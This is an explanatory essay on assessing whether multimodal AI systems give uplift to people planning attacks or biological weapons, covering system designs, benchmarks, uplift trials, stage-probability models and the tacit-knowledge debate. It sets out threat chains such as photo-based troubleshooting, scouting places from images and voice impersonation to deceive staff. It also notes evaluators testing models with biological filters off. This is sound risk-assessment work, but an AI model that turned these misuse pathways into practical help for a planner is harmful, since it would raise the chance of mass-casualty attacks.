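# How multimodal AI systems could aid harmful planning, and how that risk is assessed

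## What multimodal systems do, and what counts as help with harmful planning

Multimodal AI systems handle more than one kind of data. Besides text, they may take in photographs, recordings or live camera feeds, and some return speech, pictures or video. Most uses are ordinary, such as a cook photographing a sauce that has split or a traveller pointing a phone at a timetable in a foreign language.

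Someone who means to hurt others usually has to plan, and a system that can process images of a place, or talk while the person works, might help more than one that only answers typed questions. The UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, a forecast whose period has now ended, listed attack planning among the terrorist capabilities that AI could enhance. It also predicted that AI would amplify existing risks more than create new ones. Neither judgement separates what a system can do from how much it helps someone who already has a search engine, and much of the difficulty in assessing the risk comes from that difference.

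### Modalities

A modality is a kind of input or output that a model handles, such as text, still images, video, speech, screen control or robot commands. The simplest way to describe a system is by its inputs and outputs. A text-to-text system responds to text with text, while a text-to-image system turns a written description into a picture. Imagen 4 is nearly a pure text-to-image system. According to Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), it generates pictures from text prompts, though it also accepts image files.

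Some systems can both take in and produce a mix of media. For example, a cyclist could send a photograph of a bicycle, a recording of its clicking and a spoken question, and get back a spoken answer and the photograph with the worn part circled. Few products do all of this in one model, and "multimodal" can mean anything from a chatbot that accepts pictures to a system like this.

### One model or a chain of models

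Two voice assistants with the same inputs and outputs can work very differently inside. In a design called a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a text model writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The other design is a single model that is trained on speech and text together and processes the audio directly. Most practical systems use a cascade, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), partly because engineers can replace one component without changing the others.

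Only text passes from one component of the chain to the next, so emotion, intonation and speaking rate cannot influence the text model, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out. If the cyclist says "the brake is fine now" in a doubtful voice, the text model receives the words without the doubt. If the recogniser mishears the name of a part, every later component works from the wrong name. *FireRedChat* (2025) describes a halfway design, in which one audio model replaces both the recogniser and the text model while a separate component still produces the speech. It reports that this design inherits fewer errors and has some awareness of emotion.

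A single model that receives the tone of voice does not necessarily use it, though. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traced speaking style through four audio-language models. Probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) recovered the style with about 82–85% accuracy from the late layers of the component that encodes sound, yet the models made too little use of it in their answers. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. Erasing the text information inside two speech models brought their scores to near zero. Erasing the acoustic information lowered the score of one of them, Ultravox, by 15.7% on a task with synthetic speech and by only 3.1% on a task with natural speech. The larger drop may partly reflect artefacts of the synthetic voice. Chains performed about as well as the best speech models when the recording was clean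 and the words alone were enough for the task.

Delay seems to depend more on the particular product than on whether it uses a chain or a single model. In a simple chain, each stage waits for the one before it, and the total delay is well beyond the sub-second gaps of human conversation. But *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* gives chains the advantage on both delay and cost, at least for tasks where text is enough. *ChipChat* (2025) presents a chain with streaming components that aims at low delay, and notes that many single models lag too, because they process sound in chunks. It also cites several studies in which chains of strong components were more accurate than single speech models. Delay matters here because a person halfway through a physical task often can't wait ten seconds for an answer, as a person at a desk can.

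The design also affects testing. In a chain, an evaluator can read the transcript passed to the text model, type the same words into that model and expect much the same answer. A written test therefore covers much of the system, apart from the recogniser's errors. A single model has no intermediate transcript, and it processes sound and images by a route that typed questions don't test, so the evaluator has to send real sound and images. A useful check is a modality ablation, which removes or swaps one kind of input to see how much the result depends on it, for example by replacing the photograph of the bicycle with a written description.

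### What leading systems accept and return

By late 2026, the main general-purpose models accepted more kinds of data than they produced. The table below draws on developers' own documents: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Models overview*, Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, and Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for reasoning about physical space. The row for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released on 10 November, comes from a secondary source, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

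| System | Accepts | Returns | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Text, images | Text | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's current Claude models | Text, images | Text | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Text, images, audio, video, PDFs | Text; no image or audio generation | TecAdmin |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Text, images, video, audio | Text | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Text, images, audio, video | Video with audio | Google |

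OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to a third-party listing, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model accepts text and images but not audio or video, and outputs only text, like its predecessor.

The robotics model in the table accepts video and sound but outputs text, so other software has to turn its answer into movement. Similarly, OpenAI lists image generation and computer use as tools that GPT-6 Astra can call, and lists its real-time voice, speech-generation and transcription services as unsupported for this model. An assistant that combines Astra with image generation and speech is therefore several models and tools working together, even if the user sees one chat window.

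Google divides the work similarly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's technical summaries, lists live audio, image and video models separately from the general-purpose Gemini models. The Omni line comes closest to combining mixed input with mixed output. Its November version takes text, images and short video clips and returns text and video with sound, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, a listing compiled from Google's own pages without independent testing.

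Consumer products are moving towards live conversation. ETV Bharat's *AI Updates* (2026) reported that Meta added a voice mode to its Muse assistant on 5 November, first in the United States, and plans to bring it to its smart glasses. Meta claims that the assistant replies immediately and that users can interrupt it. Glasses make the assistant available where the user is working, which matters more for harmful planning than a slightly higher score on a written exam.

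### The Modality Maturity Index

*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) assesses how far five models that companies market as multimodal fit that description. The models are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The three researchers work at Meta, which makes Llama.

The benchmark has 893 prompts across text, images, audio, video and documents. 475 of them have one input modality and one output modality, and the rest have up to three of each. Each prompt makes clear what kind of answer is needed. A typical prompt is a request for a cookie recipe with a list of ingredients and a tutorial video, so the right answer contains text and video.

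The team meant to grade the content of the answers against human-written criteria. The models returned so few non-text outputs that the team reported a simpler measure instead, the Modality Presence Score, which ignores whether the content is any good. For each prompt it combines precision *P* (the share of returned modalities that the prompt called for) and recall *R* (the share of called-for modalities that the model returned):

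$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that answers the cookie prompt with text alone has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5, so it scores about 0.67. If the prompt calls only for audio and the model writes a paragraph instead, it scores zero regardless of the paragraph's quality.

Average scores across all prompts ranged from 15.6 out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 34.9 for GPT-5.4. Precision was close to 100 for every model because the models almost never returned the wrong kind of file, but they mostly returned only text. Only GPT-5.4 generated images itself, and no model generated any other kind of file or supplied audio, even as a link. Some prompts also failed at the input stage, largely because the model could not accept the file type. These failures were scored as zero and affected between 8.0% of prompts (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 37.0% (Claude Opus 4.6).

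The team got these numbers by querying models without tools or a system prompt. When it gave three models (two of them newer) tools for generating images, audio and video, the models produced 71% of the required modalities, compared with about a quarter in the main test. Patel and colleagues warn against using the two runs to compare performance, because they ran the second only to check the grading. An AI grader did moderately well in that check, agreeing with human judges 70.8% of the time. Still, the increase gives some idea of how much of a product's range of media can come from the software around the model.

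The low scores are weak evidence that these models can't help with harmful planning. The index measures whether a model returns the right kind of file, but a planner may need only a good written answer about a photograph. A model that excels at giving such answers but returns only text would score zero on every prompt that calls for only a diagram. Companies mostly use "multimodal" to describe the inputs a model accepts, and the ability to process those inputs would probably provide most of the extra help to a planner.

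### Planning, execution and the ground between

Planning here means choosing what to do, scouting the place and people involved, ordering the steps, and adapting the plan when the facts turn out differently. Execution means carrying out the plan. The UK government relied on this distinction when it forecast that AI could enhance attack planning, but that dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks.

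The line between planning and carrying out a plan is fairly clear when the help arrives as a document. Suppose a novice wants to replace the gear cable on a bicycle. If she gets written instructions from an AI system and then goes to the garage, the system plays no part in the repair itself. If she instead leaves her phone camera running while she works, the system can detect that the cable runs along the wrong side of a bolt and tell her, and she can move it and show the result. Changing a plan is still planning, so the system is helping her plan during the repair.

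An operational setting is one where the user acts on the answer in a real place and reports back. It doesn't strictly need a camera, since a novice could type her reports. But to type a useful report, she has to know what is worth reporting and often what the part is called, which is hardest for beginners. A photograph or live feed lets her skip that step. However, cameras miss things, and a confident wrong instruction halfway through a job can do more damage than no instruction. Success may depend on the tenth answer, after a few mistakes by both the person and the system, whereas a written exam measures the first answer to a well-posed question.

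### Uplift and tacit knowledge

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the best alternative, usually the internet alone. This baseline matters because people can already get help from other sources. If a free video already teaches the gear repair well, an AI system that explains it perfectly adds little.

Trials of multimodal systems need a second comparison, with a text-only assistant. Suppose sixty novices attempt the repair in three groups of twenty. With the internet alone, 8 succeed. With the internet and a text-only assistant, 12 succeed, and with the internet and an assistant that also accepts photographs, 13 do. The uplift from the multimodal assistant is 65% − 40%, or 25 percentage points, but the photographs account for only 5 of those points, and with groups this small, a gap of one person could easily be chance. Without the text-only group,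 the trial would still have found the 25-point uplift but could not have shown whether the photographs contributed to it.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by watching and doing, such as judging how far to tighten a spoke to straighten a bicycle wheel. In an assessment based on expert judgment rather than experiments, the UK government named tacit knowledge, along with acquiring components and manufacturing equipment, among the barriers that would persist for violent groups seeking chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It also judged that these barriers had been falling and that AI could speed up the fall.

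Multimodal systems are more directly relevant to this barrier than text-only systems are. Much of what a teacher corrects is visible, and a system with a camera feed could in principle offer some of the same corrections. The rest is learned by touch, such as how much force to use and how the metal gives, and a camera captures little of that. Whether sight or touch matters more will differ from task to task, so finding out requires experiments with people.

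### Capability tests, refusal tests and human trials

A capability test measures how well a model can help when it complies with a request. An evaluator might give a model 200 photographs of broken bicycles, ask it to identify each fault and its repair, and have mechanics mark the answers. A high score would show that the model can diagnose bicycles from pictures, but not that a beginner could follow its advice.

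A refusal test measures whether a model declines the requests it should decline and answers those it should answer, so a model that refuses every request fails. Using the same photographs, the evaluator could pair an owner's request for help fixing a slipping chain with a request for help stealing someone else's bicycle. Sending each request once as text alone and once with the picture would show whether the model's behaviour changes with the modality.

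A human trial compares what people achieve with an AI system to what others achieve without one. Here the evaluator would randomly assign beginners to work with or without the assistant, give each a real bicycle with the same fault, and count how many bicycles each group repairs. Of these methods, only a human trial measures uplift directly, but it is slow and expensive.

Evaluators often cannot run trials of dangerous tasks. They can instead use a proxy task, which is harmless but chosen because it needs the same skills as the dangerous one. The result applies to the dangerous task only to the extent that the skills match, and a trial on the proxy task cannot by itself show that they do.

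## Threat models: how seeing, speaking and acting could change a planner's work

To choose a proxy task, an evaluator needs some idea of which skills the dangerous task requires. That idea comes from a threat model, a description of who might do harm, with what skills and resources, and in what stages. To be testable, a threat model has to be more specific than "AI could help terrorists". It has to cover what the planner gives the AI system, what the system must get right, and what the planner can then do that they couldn't do before.

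Six such chains cover most of what images, sound and action might add. Much of the detailed writing about them concerns biological weapons. Sandbrink (2023) described several of them in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* before most of the technology existed, and said the risks were still largely speculative.

### Diagnosis and demonstration

In the first chain, a novice attempts a step, it fails, and she photographs the result. The model has to recognise what is wrong in the picture, link it to a cause and suggest a correction before she tries again. If all of this works, she wastes fewer attempts. Sandbrink expected AI laboratory assistants to help this way, and noted that language models can raise variables the user did not know to ask about. If she sends a photograph, she also doesn't need to know which details to report.

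The chain breaks when the cause of the failure isn't visible. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay based partly on interviews with scientists, Olvera describes how experienced biologists notice a slight cloudiness or an odd colour, which a camera might capture, but also a faint smell, which it can't. Olvera writes that someone in an improvised laboratory might not understand for weeks why the work kept failing.

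Small studies of camera-equipped glasses have found further limits. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes an assistant that combined object recognition, text reading and gaze tracking. Its developers tested it with 12 people in a laboratory, and one researcher kept a diary of using it for five days. The assistant failed to recognise some objects, took time to respond, and could not answer some questions about things no longer in view. The last weakness is serious in a diagnostic tool, because the mistake being diagnosed often happened well before anyone took the photograph.

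Demonstration is a more ambitious use of the camera. A model could turn recordings of an expert into lessons, or it could watch a novice and correct her as she works. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) pursues the first idea and reports that language models can infer unspoken rules from what experts do and write them out as decision steps for novices. The result concerns decisions, so it is weak evidence about manual skills. The method also needs a record of experts at work, which may not exist for a rare or secret task.

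Correcting a novice during the task is closer to what a human teacher does. *Pro²Assist* (2026) presents a prototype that runs on commercial smart glasses. The glasses send video, sound and motion data to a server, which works out where the wearer is in a long task and displays prompts without waiting for a question. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), another survey of smart glasses, lists further requirements for a full teaching system, including an estimate of what the learner already knows, well-timed feedback, and evidence that the skill lasts and carries over to later work. A person who follows prompts correctly once may have learned very little, but one correct performance may be enough for a planner who needs to succeed only once.

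### Places, pictures and voices

A model could also draw facts about a place from photographs or footage that the planner supplies. It could identify what they show and combine this with public information, so the planner could learn about the place without visiting it or without the skill to interpret the images. This would mostly save time and reduce the risk of attracting attention by scouting in person. But an image shows one angle at one moment, and the planner could already use maps, street-level photographs and an ordinary visit.

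According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), cyberattackers can almost always complete their reconnaissance, but the quality of what they learn varies greatly. The same is probably true of scouting physical places, which complicates the later calculations.

Multimodal systems can also produce illustrated or video instructions. The user describes a step or shows her equipment, and the system generates a diagram or clip fitted to it, which makes her less likely to misread what to do. Sandbrink predicted in 2023 that AI laboratory assistants would produce images and video. The leading general-purpose models still return mostly text, so for now such instructions usually require a separate image or video model. A generated clip can look convincing while showing a part in the wrong place, and a beginner who needs the clip is unlikely to notice. Footage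 of a real person doing the task doesn't have this problem, which may help to explain why participants in a trial of AI assistance preferred YouTube. Extremists can already find instructional material online, and the Council of Europe notes that it shapes their choice of targets and methods.

A system that converses in live speech, in a suitable voice, could deceive a stranger into giving the planner information or access. A planner who lacks the language, the accent or the nerve for such a call could gain a lot. Technical knowledge matters little here, but response delay and tone of voice matter more than in any other mechanism. The UK government's forecast to 2025 covered voice cloning and impersonation. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, his report as the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism law, Hall (2025) expected terrorists to exploit AI-generated sounds as well as text and images.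 Some defences work even when the fake voice is convincing, such as a receptionist hanging up and calling back on a known number.

### Acting through screens and machines

In the last chain, the system does some of the work. The planner states a goal, and the model looks at a screen or workspace, acts, checks the result and continues. *VisionClaw* (2026) connects smart glasses to an always-on agent of this kind and contrasts it with earlier wearable assistants that specialised in answering questions, retrieving memories or guiding the wearer through steps.

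An AI system that acts on a screen mainly saves the planner labour. One that controls machines could help more, because a robot might replace a manual skill the planner lacks. Sandbrink also notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, and that automation could let a small group do work that once needed a large one. Olvera is more cautious about the near term, because today's automated laboratories are built for particular projects and experts must calibrate each new workflow. Still, even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer.

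Some models generate biological sequences or three-dimensional shapes rather than text or images. Sandbrink expects specialised biological design tools to increase the worst harm that skilled groups could cause, and chat models to increase the number of people who could cause harm. Because a design still has to be made into a physical object, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, locates the risk in the combination of advanced models, biological data and manufacturing, and Sandbrink recommends mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Three-dimensional designs can be made on a printer, which is harder to supervise than DNA orders. WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a summary of a terrorism journal's July issue, quotes the scholar Vanda Felbab-Brown as expecting AI and 3D printing to let armed groups make more of their own weapons.

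### A stage model

How much would any of these mechanisms matter to a whole plan? Suppose a plan has five stages and fails if any one of them fails. Let $p_i$ be the chance of passing stage $i$ for someone who has passed all the earlier ones. Then

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares risks across kinds of misuse by multiplying a product like this by the number of attempts and the harm per success. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) also uses five stages, from ideation to release, to describe the creation of a biological threat. The probabilities below are illustrative and describe no real weapon or group.

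| Chance of passing each stage | Chance of overall success |
| --- | --- |
| All five at 0.5 | 3.1% |
| One at 0.8, four at 0.5 | 5.0% |
| All five at 0.6 | 7.8% |
| One at 0.01, four at 0.9 | 0.66% |
| One at 0.01, four at 1 | 1.0% |
| One at 0.02, four at 0.9 | 1.3% |

Improving one stage multiplies the overall chance of success by the ratio of that stage's new chance to its old one. Raising a stage from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the overall chance by 1.6, whatever the chances at the other four stages. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the overall chance by only 1.2, but the same improvement at all five stages multiplies it by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. An assistant that helps slightly at every stage can therefore add more risk than one that is excellent at a single stage, which is a reason to take multimodal systems seriously even if no single mechanism seems to have a large effect.

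The lower half of the table shows the opposite. When one stage is very hard, perfecting the other four raises the total chance of success from 0.66% to 1%, while doubling the chance at the hard stage raises it to 1.3%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* likewise concludes that physical bottlenecks can keep the total low despite very large gains at the stages that depend on information. A camera might therefore help if the hard stage involves a manual technique that beginners get visibly wrong, but it would do little for someone who can't obtain the materials.

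The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had the relevant protocols but failed at one laboratory step, and Sandbrink suggests that he might have succeeded with an AI assistant to tailor the instructions and help him troubleshoot. Olvera lists several other faults in the programme's production and delivery, even though the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists. If both accounts are right, help with that one step would have moved the group forward but still left it some way from a working weapon.

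Sandbrink also warns that more people may attempt the work if AI assistants make it look achievable. Ten independent attempts, each with a 3.1% chance of success, have about a 27% chance of at least one success, even if the assistant doesn't improve any individual attempt.

### Are the stages independent?

The formula does not require the stages to be independent, as long as each probability refers to people who passed the earlier stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* defines its probabilities this way, so its product is exact. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applied the same rule to a cyberattack scenario, and told its experts to assume the attacker had completed the phishing step when estimating the chance of success with malware.

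Testing each stage of a plan on a fresh group of people and multiplying the pass rates can understate the risk. This method assumes the stages are independent, but the people who reach the later stages may be mostly the capable ones. Suppose a plan has five stages, and half of all planners are capable and pass any stage with a chance of 0.9, while the other half pass with a chance of 0.1. A fresh group will pass each stage half the time, so the evaluator calculates a 3.1% chance of completing the plan (0.5⁵). But the capable half succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and the rest almost never, so the true figure is about 30%, almost ten times higher. This example is deliberately extreme.

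Treating each stage as a pass or a fail also loses information. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that its models miss cases where partial success at one step changes the odds at the next. For example, if nearly every planner can complete the scouting stage without images of a place, a test of that stage alone will find no uplift from them, even though the better information they provide could raise the chance of success two stages later. A misread photograph lowers that chance, because the planner passes the scouting stage with a false belief.

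People also get more than one try. With a 0.2 chance per attempt and five independent attempts, a novice passes a stage 67% of the time. If feedback on photographs raises the chance per attempt to 0.3, she passes 83% of the time. Assuming independent attempts is generous to the unaided novice, however. A good diagnosis helps most when someone keeps repeating a mistake without noticing it, because she may otherwise do no better in five attempts than in one. Alternative routes also raise the chance of success; if a stage has two independent routes with a 0.3 chance each, the chance that at least one works is 51%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore treats the simple product as a lower bound when planners can switch between ways of acquiring or delivering something.

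### Can words carry tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge heavily influences which probabilities an AI system can raise. If words can convey most of it, text-only chatbots have already weakened an important barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this has happened.

Brent and McKelvey start from a definition under which knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it in words, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post on their paper. They then break technical work down into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and ask which of these a language model can describe. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who, without scientific training, built a bomb in 2011 using information from the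 internet. According to the blog post, he repeatedly had to choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems, so he did much of what people usually attribute to tacit skill. Finally, Brent and McKelvey held dialogues with three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task, and judged the guidance accurate. In their June 2025 preprint, they call it a mistake to assume that such work requires tacit knowledge.

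The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can sometimes do difficult technical work alone, but it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and it involved chemistry. Living material brings other problems. Olvera stresses that a trace of contamination a chemist could ignore can multiply in a culture. The Norwegian also managed with the internet alone, which raises the baseline that any AI system must exceed to provide uplift. The dialogues are a capability test, since no novice tried to follow the advice in a lab.

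Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, takes almost the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that even a perfect protocol is incomplete, because it records only what its writers could put into words and has to be adapted to local equipment and conditions. She describes a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and sent to a production site in Kazakhstan with extensive protocols and samples. Production took five years. The staff there could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the site took three additional years of experiments.

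She also objects to narrow definitions of tacit knowledge. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team, exceeds what any member knows, and tends to disappear when the team splits up, and some is built into how an organisation works. In her view, a chatbot's instructions supply none of this knowledge, and a novice can't tell when the instructions are wrong. Even a capable group must integrate all the stages, and secrecy makes it harder to learn. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of a podcast interview with her, new tools, including AI, do not remove the barrier, because they require new expertise.

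Her evidence comes largely from state programmes that worked at industrial scale, long before an AI assistant could watch someone work, and a lone attacker might settle for far less. In the Soviet case, the visiting designers could talk, demonstrate and work with their hands, and the history doesn't show which of these closed the gap. She grants that scientists who work side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words, and that AI tools may help experts diagnose problems.

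Part of the disagreement is about terms. Sandbrink distinguishes "somatic" knowledge, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, from "weak" tacit knowledge, meaning tricks that nobody has written down but somebody could. He also lists "communal" knowledge, which he says arises where many fields of expertise meet, and he thinks an AI system trained across those fields could supply it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the same word for knowledge that a particular team creates by working together, which no amount of general training would supply.

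Another part of the dispute is about facts, and the evidence on it is thin. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific built a set of multiple-choice questions to test tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The troubleshooting questions were meant to be answerable only by people who had tried the work themselves. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested beat the 63% score of a strong individual expert (the 80th percentile of those with PhDs), but none beat the experts' 80% consensus score. These results partly favour Brent and McKelvey, because the models evidently contained a good deal of bench advice. But a written question can only test knowledge that someone has already put into words, so the results don't measure the unarticulated knowledge that the dispute is about.

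Even the size of that remainder is contested. Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get pipetting right. A reader who claims experience working with DNA replied under the essay that basic coordination is enough for the vast majority of solutions, but neither this claim nor Olvera's is a measurement.

### What each view implies for images and video

If Brent and McKelvey are right, a text-only assistant should already produce clear uplift, and images should add a modest amount, mainly because the novice would no longer have to describe what she sees. Text-only assistants would already have crossed the dangerous threshold, and a new camera feature would add little to the risk.

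Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position implies that text adds little for novices and that images add little more over the course of a project. Video might improve a visible technique, but it would not reproduce prolonged work beside an expert, a team's shared knowledge, or good management. Gains on single steps should therefore shrink over the whole project. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper about ordinary professions, supports part of this position. It argues that passing on tacit skill requires the expert's direct involvement, and that trial and error alone is an inefficient substitute.

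Sandbrink's categories lead to a third prediction, that the benefit of images varies greatly from task to task. It should be large where mistakes are visible and the correction is easy to state, and close to zero where the skill depends on touch. I find this the most plausible of the three predictions, but it is also the hardest to refute, because almost any mixture of results would fit it. A trial with internet, text-only and camera groups could distinguish between the predictions if it followed novices through several linked steps instead of one. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes less ambitious early evaluations at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which people asked GPT-4o for help with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive and using a centrifuge.

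### The inflection points of 2024

Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues (2024) tried to consider both whether a mechanism of misuse is possible and whether anyone uses it. Their July 2024 briefing for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the UK's Alan Turing Institute, is titled *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*. It draws on government practitioners and existing research to forecast "inflection points" at which generative AI could sharply increase risk in malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning. It also takes account of how ready malicious actors were to adopt the technology. CREST's *The Growing Importance of AI Evaluation in Addressing Security Risks*, an article from a British security research centre, lists the main points in each area.

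For attack planning, the relevant capabilities are adaptability to context, integration with narrow AI tools, and automated targeting. Adaptability partly exists already. Assistants that accept photographs are ordinary products, and prototypes such as *Pro²Assist* follow a wearer through a task, although guiding someone reliably through a long and unfamiliar job is harder. Integration with narrow tools already exists in legitimate science. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes specialised biological tools as components of increasingly automated workflows. The combination is therefore available in principle, but this doesn't show that a malicious novice could operate it. The status of automated targeting is best left open, because reasoning about a room from video is still far from selecting and attacking someone in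 it.

Multimodal AI could aid radicalisation through greater social awareness and persuasiveness, and through better retrieval of documents to tailor a message. CREST's *Technology Evolves the Tactics* reports that an Islamic State media operation used generative AI to create lifelike news presenters, with video, audio and text in various languages. The group has clearly adopted multimodal output, but we cannot tell from this report whether the presenters persuade more people than older propaganda did.

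The briefing's points on malicious code include the use of advanced programming tools, the autonomous creation of sophisticated malware, and cooperation between malicious agents. AI coding agents now routinely use advanced programming tools. The other two capabilities should be judged with cyber evaluations, and images and speech have little bearing on them.

The evidence on how ready terrorists are to adopt AI is mixed. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* says most terrorist groups avoid risky innovation because a failed experiment wastes time and resources and damages their reputation. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* looks at how terrorists repurpose technology and argues that AI has so far made them more efficient without transforming what they can do. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, is more worried,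 and reports warnings from practitioners in extremism prevention that advanced models are starting to close the gap between what extremists intend and what they have the expertise to do. These positions are compatible if the early adopters are individuals, who have no organisation's reputation to protect and may gain the most from an assistant that makes up for their lack of colleagues. Evaluations are poorly designed to test this. CREST reports that 85.6% examine what models can do and 5.3% examine how people interact with them, and it names multimodal systems among the remaining gaps.

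## Capability benchmarks that need images or video

In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models before release, ran four biology question-and-answer tests on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three of the four have only written questions, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a model can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. The fourth, the Virology Capabilities Test, includes images. In mid-2025 it was one of the three public benchmarks that AI companies used most often in their biological risk assessments.

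### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues published the test in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which are about practical laboratory work, especially finding out why an experiment has gone wrong. The questions cover methods with both legitimate and harmful uses, but leave out overtly hazardous material. According to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a critique from the research organisation Epoch AI, the virologists also aimed for questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet.

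A question about bicycles in the same format might show a photograph of a wheel, explain that it began to rub after the owner replaced two spokes, and list seven statements about the cause and the repair. Whoever answers has to select every true statement and no false ones. If $S_i$ is the set of true statements in question $i$ and $\hat S_i$ is the set selected, the score over $N$ questions is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat S_i = S_i]$$

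where the bracketed term equals 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Guessing earns almost nothing. Each question has between four and ten statements, and if at least one is true, four statements allow 15 possible answers and ten allow 1,023.

The rule also makes scores look low. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 81% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole question right only 23% of the time (0.81⁷). At 91% per statement, the score more than doubles to 52%. This calculation is simplified, but the two totals are close to the real scores of experts and of a leading model in 2026, so the gap in knowledge may be smaller than the gap in scores. Ho and Berg note that this format was harder for models than picking a single correct option or writing a free answer.

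Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, even with internet access. They generally answered only those questions, while a model answers the whole test. This should favour the experts, since a specialist in one family of viruses loses no marks for knowing little about another.

Such a low average might also mean that some official answers are wrong or disputable. Ho and Berg acknowledge that the questions approach the limits of what experts agree on, but they find it implausible that half are unanswerable for this reason, because the experts reviewed them so thoroughly.

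### How models compared with the experts

According to Cai's (2025) talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, already matched the median virologist on the test. By June 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. Anthropic had described the test as saturated because models were beating the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since 43.8% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

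Scores improved. The early version of GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% in April 2026 on the full set of 322 questions, images included. It was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio ran the model at least ten times with OpenAI's filtering of biological content switched off and observed no refusals. A refusal earns no marks, so a model that refuses questions can look less capable than it is. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the intended launch version of a later OpenAI model with a "railfree", or "helpful-only", version. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard that also tracks when a test stops distinguishing between new models.

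### Beam and the text-only subset

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection released Beam, a model that anyone can download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's accuracy on the Virology Capabilities Test as 52%. GPT-5.5 has the same score, but the two models answered different sets of questions, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Model | Questions in the version used | Questions answered | Images included | Score | Source |
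| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (early version) | 322 | 322 | Yes | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Beam | 279 | 107 | No | 52% | Reflection |

Reflection used the July 2026 revision of the test, which has 279 questions. Reflection left out 172 of them because they need images, so Beam's score is based on the remaining 107, or 38% of the test. These 107 questions are the text-only subset, the part of a multimodal benchmark that a model can answer without images, sound or video.

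If Beam answered a share $x$ of the image questions correctly, its score on the whole test would be

$$\frac{107}{279}\times 52\% + \frac{172}{279}\times x$$

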